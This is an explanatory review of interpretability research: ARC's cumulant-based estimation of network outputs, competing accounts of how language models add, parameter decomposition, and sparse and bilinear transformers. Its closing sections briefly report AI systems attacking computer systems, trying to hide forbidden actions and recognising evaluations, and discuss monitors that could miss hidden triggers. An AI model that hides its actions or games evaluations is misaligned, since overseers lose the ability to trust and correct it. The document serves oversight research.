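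They would like to replace such judgements with a program, called a heuristic estimator, that takes a quantity and a set of arguments and returns a best guess of the quantity's value. A simple one would return the midpoint between the highest proven lower bound and the lowest proven upper bound. Suppose that A and B are each 0 or 1, and nobody can prove anything else about them. Exactly one of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) equals 1, so the four estimates should add up to 1. The midpoint rule estimates each as ½, so its estimates add up to 2. Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a reasonable estimator should have, and in 2022 they knew of no estimator with all six. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) proposes another requirement, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

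### The average output of one neuron

Cumulant propagation applies this reasoning to a neural network. It starts from the input distribution and approximates the distribution of the activations layer by layer, without running the network on any input.

The simplest case is one ReLU neuron whose input z is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Negative inputs contribute nothing, so the mean output is

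∫₀^∞ z · e^(−z²/2σ²) / (σ√(2π)) dz = σ/√(2π) ≈ 0.399σ

The mean of the squared output is σ²/2, half of what it would be without the ReLU, so the variance is σ²/2 − σ²/(2π), or about 0.341σ².

Both results are exact, but the next layer is harder to analyze because its inputs are no longer Gaussian. Take two independent neurons of this kind with σ = 1 and outputs h₁ and h₂, and let a neuron in the next layer compute ReLU(h₁ − h₂). Its input has mean 0 and variance 0.682, or a standard deviation of 0.826. If we treat this input as Gaussian, we get a mean output of 0.399 × 0.826, or 0.329. The true value is 1/(2√π), or 0.282, so the estimate is 17% too high.

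The approximation improves quickly with width, because a sum of many independent terms is close to Gaussian. If the second neuron instead adds 128 such outputs and subtracts another 128, the error falls to about 0.04%.

### Passing cumulants through a layer

Cumulants are numbers that summarise a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. All higher cumulants of a Gaussian are zero, so a distribution's higher cumulants measure how far it is from Gaussian. The third cumulant of one neuron measures how lopsided its distribution is, and the joint third cumulant of three neurons can reveal a dependence that is absent from every pair of them.

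*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* tracks all cumulants up to some order K. The inputs are independent Gaussians, so initially the mean vector μ is zero, the covariance matrix Σ is the identity and all higher cumulants are zero. The effect of a weight matrix W on the cumulants can be computed exactly. The mean becomes Wμ and the covariance becomes WΣWᵀ. The third cumulants form a three-dimensional table, which is multiplied by W once along each dimension.

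For the activation function, the method uses a Hermite expansion. This writes a function as a sum of polynomials that are uncorrelated with each other when the input is Gaussian. For the ReLU with σ = 1, it begins

ReLU(z) = 0.399 + 0.5z + 0.199(z² − 1) − 0.017(z⁴ − 6z² + 3) + …

The constant term is the mean output from before. If the inputs of two neurons are jointly Gaussian with correlation ρ, only matching terms contribute to the covariance of their outputs, which is

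0.25ρ + 0.080ρ² + 0.007ρ⁴ + …

In a wide random network, the correlation between two different neurons is typically of order 1/√n, where n is the width. For n = 256 that is about 0.06, and the first term of the series alone is within about 2% of the full sum. But a neuron's correlation with itself is 1, and the first term then gives a variance of 0.25 instead of 0.341. The method therefore calculates variances exactly and uses the shortened series only for pairs of different neurons. It treats repeated neurons in higher cumulants similarly. Without these steps and a related correction for odd K, the error stops shrinking as the network gets wider.

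Third cumulants then refine the means. Suppose that a neuron's input has mean μ, standard deviation σ and skewness g (its third cumulant divided by σ³). With a = μ/σ and p the standard bell curve, the skewness changes the ReLU's mean output by about

−σ · (g/6) · a · p(a)

For μ = σ = 1 and g = 0.2, this lowers the estimate from 1.083 to 1.075.

The method repeats these steps for every layer and returns the mean of the output. It applies the presumption of independence when it drops the cumulants above order K, which amounts to assuming that the neurons have no further links that matter. Tracking only the means and the average variance (K = 1) takes about as much compute as running the network twice. Tracking all the covariances (K = 2) takes about as much as 3.5n runs for a network of width n, or about 900 runs at width 256.

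### A saving that grows with width

To reach a mean squared error of ε², sampling needs about 1/ε² runs, and each run takes about n² operations. The total is n²/ε². The paper proves that cumulant propagation can reach the same error in about n/ε² operations, which is faster by a factor of the width. The theorem has several conditions:

- The number of layers stays fixed while the width grows.
- The weights are independent Gaussians with variance 2/n, and the inputs are Gaussian too.
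- The activation functions are polynomials.
- The target ε² is no larger than about 1/n², but does not shrink faster than every power of 1/n.

The theorem ignores constant factors and averages the error over random weights, so it guarantees nothing about an individual network. The saving over sampling comes from storing the third and higher cumulants compactly. Without this compact storage, the proof shows only that the method matches sampling.

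The experiments used the ReLU, which the theorem does not cover. At width 256 with four hidden layers, the best versions of the method needed roughly 10 to 100 times fewer arithmetic operations than sampling for the same error, and sometimes even fewer. With two hidden layers, they needed around 1,000 times fewer. With eight, the method did worse than sampling when it tracked fourth cumulants. When compared by running time instead of operations, the researchers' unoptimised code often did worse than sampling.

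The method also did well on rare events. The researchers replaced the last ReLU with a function that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the mean output is a probability. They measured error relative to the true probability so that guessing zero would not score well. With enough compute for 5,695 runs, sampling is worse than guessing zero for probabilities below about 1 in 5,700. Third-order cumulant propagation had a relative error below 30% at probabilities 100 times smaller, around two in a million. It beat every alternative tested until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller, beyond which no method did much better than guessing zero. One alternative, which used samples to fit a Gaussian to the last neuron's input, did worse because the third cumulant matters in the tails.

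ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* extends the approach to other random problems, such as estimating how many solutions a random logical formula has.

### Deep and narrow networks

Every layer adds error to the estimate. For a network with L hidden layers, the researchers conjecture that the mean squared error is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ, and their experiments roughly match this. The conjectured bound grows more slowly with depth than the bounds in worst-case proofs, where errors compound, but sampling error does not grow with depth.

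The first phase of ARC's contest also tested estimation methods on random networks, with 32 layers of 256 neurons, so L/n was 1/8. AIcrowd, which ran the contest with ARC, reported in *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* that the best methods in the first phase tended to be variations of sampling. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a contestant's survey of the published entries, reports that the advantage of third-order propagation at width 256 fell from a factor of 46 with four layers to 1.3 with 32.

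The organisers then switched to 16 layers of 1,024 neurons to make cumulant methods more competitive. This lowers the ratio of depth to width, L/n, to 1/64, the same as for four layers of 256. In *Everything we tried*, the contestant 504aldo, who directed the AI model Claude to write all the code, reports that a third-order method beat sampling by a factor of about 200 on these networks. The results of the two phases thus fit the conjecture that this ratio matters more than depth alone.

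Part of 504aldo's gain came from a pattern in the fourth cumulants. Tracking them in full would have taken too much compute, but the part that mattered was nearly proportional to the covariance matrix, with a single constant per layer. Using this pattern halved the error with no extra compute. However, 504aldo fitted the constants to eight example networks and does not know why the pattern holds. This is hard to reconcile with ARC's rule against assuming that unseen cases resemble those already seen, although the cases here are networks rather than inputs.

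The method performs poorly at small widths, and tracking more cumulants can make it worse. Nobody knows whether a mechanistic method can match sampling when the width stays fixed and the required error shrinks towards zero, or when the depth grows without limit. ARC expects random recurrent networks to be much harder than these feedforward ones, because reusing the same weights at every step can create structure that is very unlikely with independent layers. AlgZoo's 432-weight network is recurrent, narrow and trained, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

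### Why trained weights are harder

None of the guarantees so far covers a trained network. The researchers trained one small network, with hidden layers of eight neurons, to imitate a random network with hidden layers of 16. They minimised a cumulant estimate of the loss instead of a sampled one. This was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because the estimates become less reliable once the weights are no longer random.

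A small example shows how learned structure can make the method's estimate wrong. Let a and b be independent random signs, each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let c = ab. Any two of the three are independent. A neuron that computes ReLU(a + b + c − 2) outputs 1 when all three signs are positive and 0 otherwise. All three are positive whenever a and b are both 1, so the neuron's average output is ¼. Treating all three signs as independent would give ⅛.

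The joint third cumulant of a, b and c is 1, so a third-order method could detect this link. But if the last of k signs is the product of the others, only a cumulant of order k can detect the link, and a layer of n neurons has about nᵏ such cumulants. Random weights are unlikely to single out such a combination, but training can whenever doing so lowers the loss.

Hilton suggests giving the estimator "advice" about which higher-order links to track and updating the advice after every training step. The advice might describe a structured distribution from which the trained weights look like a random draw. Gromov's formula for clock addition is a simple example, since it specifies the cosine form of the weights and leaves the phases random. Hilton does not think the proposal works exactly as stated. For example, a network might first scramble its own weights with a function that is hard to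 invert. A short description of the weights would then not usefully describe the values the network computes with.

There has been some progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which training changes only the second layer of weights. Low-order cumulants may not be enough even for these networks. ARC's approach is to approximate the network by a polynomial and record the polynomial's coefficients as advice during training. The output's cumulants are infinite sums built from these coefficients, and in 2025 ARC was still looking for an efficient way to compute these sums.

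Michael Winer's case for ARC's plan to monitor training draws on cryptography. Most cryptographers believe that one can rewrite any program so that no efficient observer can learn more from the code than from its inputs and outputs. If someone disguised a network's weights this way, analysing them afterwards would be hopeless, and only a record of training could help. This worst-case argument does not show that ordinary training disguises anything.

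### The matching-sampling conjecture

The matching sampling principle is ARC's name for the conjecture, mentioned earlier, that a suitable explanation always lets a mechanistic method match sampling. To state it precisely, let c be a randomly chosen question about a network, such as its average output when part of the input is fixed. Let A(c) be the true answer, E(c) the mechanistic estimate and V(c) the variance of the output for that question. With the computing needed for 1/ε² runs, the estimate should satisfy

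average of (E(c) − A(c))² ≤ ε² × average of V(c)

where both averages are over the questions. The right-hand side is the expected squared error of sampling.

A stronger version also requires a way to find the explanation. For any training algorithm, there should be a second algorithm that monitors training and produces the explanation in at most a constant multiple of the training time. If the two took equally long, the total computing time would double, which ARC considers easily worthwhile to avoid a catastrophe.

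The argument for the conjecture is that a large deviation from a heuristic estimate must have a cause. Suppose a simple analysis predicts that a circuit with 100 binary inputs will output 1 in 50% of cases, but the true figure is 49%. Sampling would detect the difference after about 10,000 runs. If the cause is that several gates share inputs, an explanation can describe the resulting correlations. If instead only ten of the inputs matter, and the outputs for their 1,024 combinations happen to average 0.49, the explanation can identify those ten inputs and the estimator can check every combination.

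This argument assumes that such causes always have short descriptions, which nobody has proved. Winer admits that ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem where an estimator has to use this kind of structure. He adds that continued failure on simple examples would be a serious warning sign.

In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, describes two bets. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations. He thinks this is very likely, since mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained nearly every surprising result of this sort. The second is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, so explaining a neural network would not be much harder than training it. He thinks this is less likely than not, and gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its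 researchers' work obsolete.

### Estimates that nobody can read

An algorithm would use these explanations to calculate the estimates. ARC does not expect people to read them, and an explanation might be as long as the network's weights and just as incomprehensible. ARC calls its goal full, algorithmic understanding, in contrast to the partial, human understanding that most interpretability research seeks. A summary of a 2025 talk by Hilton suggests that the matching sampling principle could provide a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability.

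This can reasonably be called understanding, because the explanation must support accurate answers to many randomly chosen questions and should help predict failures that no test has triggered.

The results on random networks are weaker evidence for this view than they may seem, because "the weights are random" already describes all the structure in those networks, and the estimator only has to calculate from there. The calculation also doesn't give a compressed description of the network. One layer of 256 neurons has about 2.8 million distinct third cumulants, more than eight times the number of weights in the whole network with four hidden layers. The compact storage reduces this number but doesn't make the result readable.

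A developer with an accurate failure rate for a trained network would still not know which inputs cause the failures or whether the failures matter. ARC's plan partly avoids this problem, since the developer could train the network to lower the estimated rate without knowing the reasons behind it. But the developer would have to trust an explanation that nobody can check by reading it, and ARC does not require the estimator to check it either. ARC argues that it would be enough to prove that the estimates are accurate on average over training runs. People could check such a proof without reading any particular explanation, but ARC does not yet have one for networks in which training changes every layer.

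## Approximate descriptions of language models

Researchers who want an account of a language model that people can read, unlike ARC's explanations, have to accept an approximate one for now. They can fit a formula to one of the model's computations, split its weights into simpler parts, or train a different model that is easier to describe.

### Two accounts of addition

Clock addition has a formula, so ordinary addition is a natural place to look for one in a language model. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) examines how three models with six to eight billion parameters add two numbers between 0 and 99. GPT-J gets 80.5% of the sums right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama-3.1-8B 98.0%.

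In these models, the activations for a number a are roughly a linear function of nine quantities: a itself, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this shape a generalised helix, because a circle combined with a straight line makes a helix.

Each circle could work like a clock. To add 37 and 25 on the circle with period 10, start with their positions: 37 lies seven tenths of the way round and 25 lies five tenths. These add up to twelve tenths, which is the same position as two tenths, so the last digit is 2. The circle with period 100 gives 62, but neighbouring answers are only 3.6° apart there, compared with 36° on the circle with period 10. The straight line can distinguish 62 from 162.

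To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers gave it a sum whose first number was not a and replaced the activations for that number with the fitted helix for a. They measured how much this raised the logit of the answer that would be correct if the first number were a. The table compares the helix with the real activations and with two other approximations that also use nine numbers.

| Inserted activations | a + b | a ÷ 5, rounded down | a × 1.5 |
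|---|---|---|---|
| Real activations for a | 8.34 | 5.48 | 7.86 |
| Helix | 7.21 | 4.55 | 5.16 |
| Nine directions in which the activations vary most | 6.13 | 5.24 | 6.65 |
| Polynomial in a | 3.09 | 4.55 | 4.84 |

For addition, the helix has 86% of the effect of the real activations, more than the nine directions, which involve no formula. For the other two tasks in the table, the nine directions do better, so the activations must contain something useful that the helix leaves out.

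Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the computation through GPT-J. Attention heads copy the helices for a and b to the last position, MLP layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for a + b, and later layers turn that helix into logits. With all but about 1% of the neurons fixed at their average values, the model still completed 80% of the sums.

The researchers replaced the input to each of these 4,587 neurons with a formula made of straight lines and waves in a, b and a + b. The formula has 27 fitted numbers per neuron, whereas a table of the neuron's input for every sum would have 10,000 entries. With these formulas, the model performed about 75% as well as it did with the real inputs.

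The formula compresses the neurons' behaviour well, but it can include waves in a + b, so it does not explain the central step of getting from a and b to their sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model uses identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, but they could not isolate this calculation. In Gromov's network, squaring produces the necessary products. Yip and colleagues found that an MLP layer can also produce the right wave by a form of numerical integration, so finding the wave does not show how the model computes it.

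In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models and reached a different conclusion. They argue that the models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a combination of many partial rules. For the prompt 226 − 68, for example, one neuron in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model responds because the result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to different patterns, such as an even first number. Each adds a little to the logit of 158, and together they make it the largest.

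For each of the four basic operations, the researchers examined the 3,200 most important neurons in the later layers and matched 91% of them to at least one type of rule. They then switched off all the neurons of one type at a time. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on prompts where the rule applied, and by less on other prompts. The drop is only partial because several types of rule support each answer and neurons do not always respond when their rule applies.

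Nikankin and colleagues also report that the components they selected account for 96% of the model's performance, but this is not comparable to the 75% for the trigonometric formula. To get the 96%, they kept those components intact and replaced everything else with averages, which shows that they found the right parts of the model. The 91% is the share of neurons with a label, and a neuron gets a label if its most activating prompts overlap enough with those the rule predicts. Neither figure measures how well the model would work if the rules replaced the neurons. The 75% does measure the effect of a replacement, but only of the neurons' inputs and only for addition.

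The two accounts overlap more than their titles suggest. A wave in *a* with period 2 distinguishes even numbers from odd ones, and a wave in *a + b* with period 10 picks out answers with a particular last digit. The same neuron can therefore fit both descriptions, as happened with the rival accounts of group multiplication. The remaining dispute is whether the neurons form one procedure. Nikankin and colleagues consider waves only part of the mechanism, while Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that their algorithm could be one of several that a model uses at once. There is good evidence that the models use periodic representations for addition, but much less evidence that a single algorithm produces the answers.

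Both teams worked mainly with prompts that the models answer correctly, even though GPT-J gets almost one sum in five wrong. Nikankin and colleagues also compared 50 prompts that the model answered correctly with 50 that it answered incorrectly. On average, the failures had more matching neurons than the successes, but these neurons gave slightly less support to the right answer. This difference may help explain why the model fails, but it is far from enough to predict which sums it will get wrong.

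The heuristics also develop differently from the solutions in clock networks, where accuracy on unseen pairs can jump. In Pythia-6.9B, the heuristics accumulated gradually between training steps 23,000 and 143,000. Switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy to nearly zero at every checkpoint, so the researchers found no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier mechanism.

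### Splitting the weights into parts

A formula for addition describes only a tiny part of what a language model does. Parameter decomposition is meant to describe all of it. The method writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts, and the network needs only a few of them for any particular input. Each part has the form UVᵀ, so its output is the vector U multiplied by the dot product of V and the input.

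The singular value decomposition also splits a matrix into parts of this form, but it doesn't depend on the rest of the network, and it gives no more parts than the matrix has rows or columns. Suppose a network maps five inputs to two hidden neurons, and usually only one input is nonzero. The first matrix has two rows and five columns, so the decomposition gives at most two parts. But when only the third input is nonzero, only the third column affects the output, so the useful parts are the five columns.

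Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, find such parts by training them:

1. Each weight matrix becomes a sum of parts, and training pushes this sum towards the original matrix.
2. A small auxiliary network predicts how important each part is for the current input, as a number g between 0 and 1.
3. The method multiplies each part by a random number between g and 1, and training penalises any change in the network's output.
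4. A further penalty pushes every g towards zero.

A part with g = 1 always keeps its full strength, while one with g = 0 can shrink by any amount. The method can therefore give a part low importance only if the network works without it, however much the other unimportant parts shrink. This is stricter than removing all the unimportant parts at once, because two parts that cancel each other could be removed together without changing the output, even if removing just one would change it.

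In the example with five inputs, the method recovered all five columns, with an average cosine of 1.000 and lengths within about 1% of the originals. A harder test used a network that approximates x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 inputs with only 50 neurons. The method split the first matrix into 100 parts, one for each input, and treated the second as a single block.

An earlier method split that second matrix into 100 parts, which Bushnaq and colleagues attribute to a badly chosen setting. Their method also depends on its settings. If the penalty on g is too weak, several parts share one function, and if it is too strong, the second matrix breaks into too many parts. Researchers can choose the settings that give the expected answer on a toy network, but nobody knows the right parts of a language model in advance.

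*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The new method shrinks the unimportant parts at random, but it also searches for the combination of reductions that does the most damage and trains the parts to withstand it. This search resembles the worst-case replacement in Gross and colleagues' proofs, but it may miss the worst case.

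The decomposition covers every weight matrix except those for the embeddings. It has about 10,000 parts in regular use, and the model needs about 205 of them at each position in a text. For each weight matrix, the parts plus a leftover matrix add up exactly to the original weights. Any list of parts can be made exact this way, so exactness alone is no achievement. The table shows how well the model works without the leftover matrices.

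| Version of the model | Loss | Equally likely tokens with the same loss | Training compute at which the original reached this loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 15.0 | 100% |
| All parts at full strength | 2.72 | 15.2 | 82% |
| Unimportant parts shrunk at random | 2.84 | 17.1 | 27% |
| Only parts with g above 0 | 2.94 | 18.9 | 12% |
| Only parts with g above 0.5 | 3.02 | 20.5 | 8% |

The supposedly sufficient parts perform about as well as the original model did after 12% of its training. The difference in loss looks small because most of the reduction in a language model's loss happens early in training, but the abilities it gains later may be the ones people most want to explain.

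The decomposition is also fragile in the worst case. Bushnaq and colleagues used an optimiser to search for the most damaging amounts by which to shrink each unimportant part, and measured the change in the output probabilities as a KL divergence. The divergence was 0.8 after 20 optimisation steps and 25 after 160, compared with 67 when every weight matrix is deleted. Shrinking the "unimportant" parts is therefore harmless in most combinations but not all. The researchers argue that complete robustness to such attacks is not necessarily desirable, and they do not claim to have achieved it.

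The compression is large for a single position but not for the whole model. Each part of an attention matrix has 1,536 numbers, and each part of an MLP matrix has 3,840. The 205 parts needed at one position therefore contain 0.3 to 0.8 million numbers, or 1% to 3% of the 28 million decomposed weights. But the full list of 10,000 parts contains 15 to 38 million numbers. By the compression standard used earlier, the decomposition is useful only if its parts are easier to understand than the weights.

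There is some evidence that the parts found by parameter decomposition are interpretable. Many respond to recognisable kinds of text, and some combine several attention heads into one interpretable operation. The researchers used this understanding to edit by hand how the model predicts emoticons. It is less clear whether parameter decomposition does better than transcoders. It preserved more of the model's performance for a given number of active parts when each method used its usual training objective, but this advantage disappeared when the objectives matched.

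### Training a network that is easier to describe

Both approaches so far start from a model that nobody designed to be understood. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead tried to make transformers easier to understand by forcing most of their weights to zero while training them on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

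They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of components that still gave a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. They held all other components at their average activations. The resulting circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. Removing only a circuit's components from the full model badly damaged its performance on the task.

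One circuit decides whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. It works in two steps:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds positively to either kind of opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string, where it determines the answer.

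The circuit has nine connections, but its four main components (the two neurons and two channels in the attention head) have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so most of those connections do something else. A complete description of the components would have to explain those connections too.

A second circuit closes lists in Python, which need two closing brackets if one list is inside another. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. The average falls as the text gets longer, so the model should fail on long nested lists. Two opening brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give only 0.05, less than the 0.1 for a single bracket among ten. As predicted, the model often failed to close long nested lists correctly, and ordinary models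 of similar ability made the same mistake.

This is stronger evidence than a good fit to the model's correct answers, because the explanation predicted an error the researchers had not yet seen. Neither account of addition predicted such an error, nor did the explanations of AlgZoo's 432-weight network. But each circuit took a researcher about a day, and Gao and colleagues chose the three they studied by hand for their apparent simplicity.

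*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights in weight-sparse transformers have their own explanation, far more than in ordinary models. It also points out that one weight can contribute to several circuits in different ways, so explaining weights individually would not yet explain how they work together.

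Sparsity greatly reduces a model's capability. At a fixed total size, a sparser model has smaller circuits but makes worse predictions. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Training is also very inefficient, partly because it computes gradients even for the weights it sets to zero. At the sparsest setting, it computes about 1,000 gradients for every weight that stays nonzero. Gao and colleagues doubt that sparse models will ever match the most capable models. They have begun training sparse models to imitate ordinary ones layer by layer, which could help explain the ordinary ones, but those results are preliminary.

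Using bilinear layers sacrifices much less. The activation function usually prevents algebraic analysis, so these layers drop it and multiply two linear functions of the input instead. Each neuron computes (w · x)(v · x). If w and v are equal, the neuron squares w · x, as in Gromov's network.

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, use the fact that any chosen output of such a layer is a quadratic function xᵀQx, where Q is a symmetric matrix that one can calculate from the weights. If e₁, e₂, … are its perpendicular eigenvectors and λ₁, λ₂, … are the eigenvalues, then

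output = λ₁(e₁ · x)² + λ₂(e₂ · x)² + …

For example, the output x₁x₂ has eigenvalues ½ and −½, and the formula becomes

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

The exact construction for clock addition uses the same trick to multiply two cosines. The formula for a bilinear layer has no error term and requires no symmetry in the task or the data.

The description is also short if most of the eigenvalues are close to zero. In networks that recognise handwritten digits, keeping only a few eigenvectors for each digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. The most important eigenvectors looked like strokes or whole digits, and they were similar across training runs, with cosine similarities between 0.8 and 0.9.

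In another test, a network had to classify images by whether they resembled either a hidden target image or its negative. Earlier researchers had worked out this rule for a different kind of network using the dataset and a hint. Pearce and colleagues read the target from one large eigenvector of a bilinear network. A single eigenvector is enough because squaring its match with the input gives the same result for the target and its negative.

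Bilinear layers reach the same loss as ordinary layers when trained for the same time, and a slightly higher loss when trained on the same amount of data. Their main limitation is that the exact formula covers little of the model. Each output has its own matrix Q, and these matrices generally do not share eigenvectors. For example, the matrix for the output x₁x₂ has eigenvectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), while the matrix for x₁² has the eigenvector (1, 0). Adding a second bilinear layer makes the output a fourth-degree polynomial of the original input, which a single matrix cannot describe. The attention layers also still contain a softmax.

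Pearce and colleagues found that a small circuit in a language model reverses the sentiment of the predicted next word after "not". They used sparse autoencoders to identify the concepts in the layer's inputs and outputs. The description of the layer is exact, but the concepts that make it readable come from the autoencoders, which are approximate.

### Ambitious and pragmatic interpretability

None of these methods comes close to a complete account of a leading language model, and researchers disagree about whether to keep trying to produce one. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. The team now chooses problems that bear directly on whether advanced AI goes well, prefers those where its skills give it an advantage, and judges progress by experiments.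 Nanda had co-written two of the reverse-engineering studies described earlier, on attention-only transformers and on group multiplication.

In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda cites Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude 4.5 Sonnet as an influence. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it, which can make test results misleading. Researchers can look for signs of it in a model's activations without knowing how the rest of the model works.

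Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team's main aim used to be to understand neural networks fully by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how those interact. The team now prioritizes work that could help AI safety immediately or within about 18 months, along with research that describes models at other levels of abstraction.

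One reason is that people can rely less on a model's written reasoning than before. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is that AI systems have already misbehaved in serious ways, including attacking real computer systems and trying to hide forbidden actions. Investigators soon need to be able to tell what a model was representing when it acted.

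Lindsey argues that as written reasoning becomes less useful as evidence, it becomes more urgent to improve, test and deploy white-box monitors, which inspect a model's internal activations.

Advocates of the ambitious goal had already explained why they want more than this. Goodfire, the company that decomposed the 67-million-parameter model, argues that finding a "Paris feature" is useful, but that really understanding the model means knowing how it builds and uses that feature. Bushnaq and colleagues add that methods that only describe activations replace the model's computation with functions of a different kind, which makes it hard to predict how the model will behave on new kinds of data or to edit its weights precisely.

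This matters most for failures nobody has seen, such as the hidden triggers discussed earlier. A monitor that detects known kinds of misbehaviour may miss an unknown kind, but a full account of the weights would in principle include the mechanism behind it. This is the strongest argument for continuing the ambitious programme, and it holds even though present-day problems are urgent.

However, it does not show that the programme can succeed. In a May 2026 forum post, also titled *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the Goodfire team says that parameter decomposition is more or less ready for use on models that people care about. This looks optimistic given the results for the small model. Its active parts recover only the performance the model had early in training, and a determined search can still find combinations of supposedly unimportant parts that wreck the output.

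A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* writes that transformers do not seem very sparse. If a model used most of its mechanisms a little on every input, no method could find a small set that was enough. The commenter still thinks small transformers might have satisfying explanations that people can understand, because the world these transformers model can probably be explained in sparse terms.

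Rare mechanisms are another difficulty. Bushnaq and colleagues count a part as in use only if its average importance is above one in a million. A mechanism that was essential at one position in ten million and irrelevant everywhere else would fall below this threshold. Training would also do little to separate it from the leftover matrix. The decomposition could therefore miss the kind of hidden trigger that motivates the search for a complete account, unless someone supplied texts that activated the trigger.

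Vigouroux and Sharkey, in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, offer something of a compromise. They consider it risky to fully decompose large models because doing so takes so much computing, so they separate only the parts that process chosen inputs and put everything else into one large catch-all component. From a small language model, they extracted a submodel that handles only CSS, the code that controls how web pages look. The result still describes the model's own weights, as the ambitious side wants, and it answers a specific question with less computing, as the pragmatic side wants. But a mechanism that acts only on inputs nobody chose would remain in the catch-all component.
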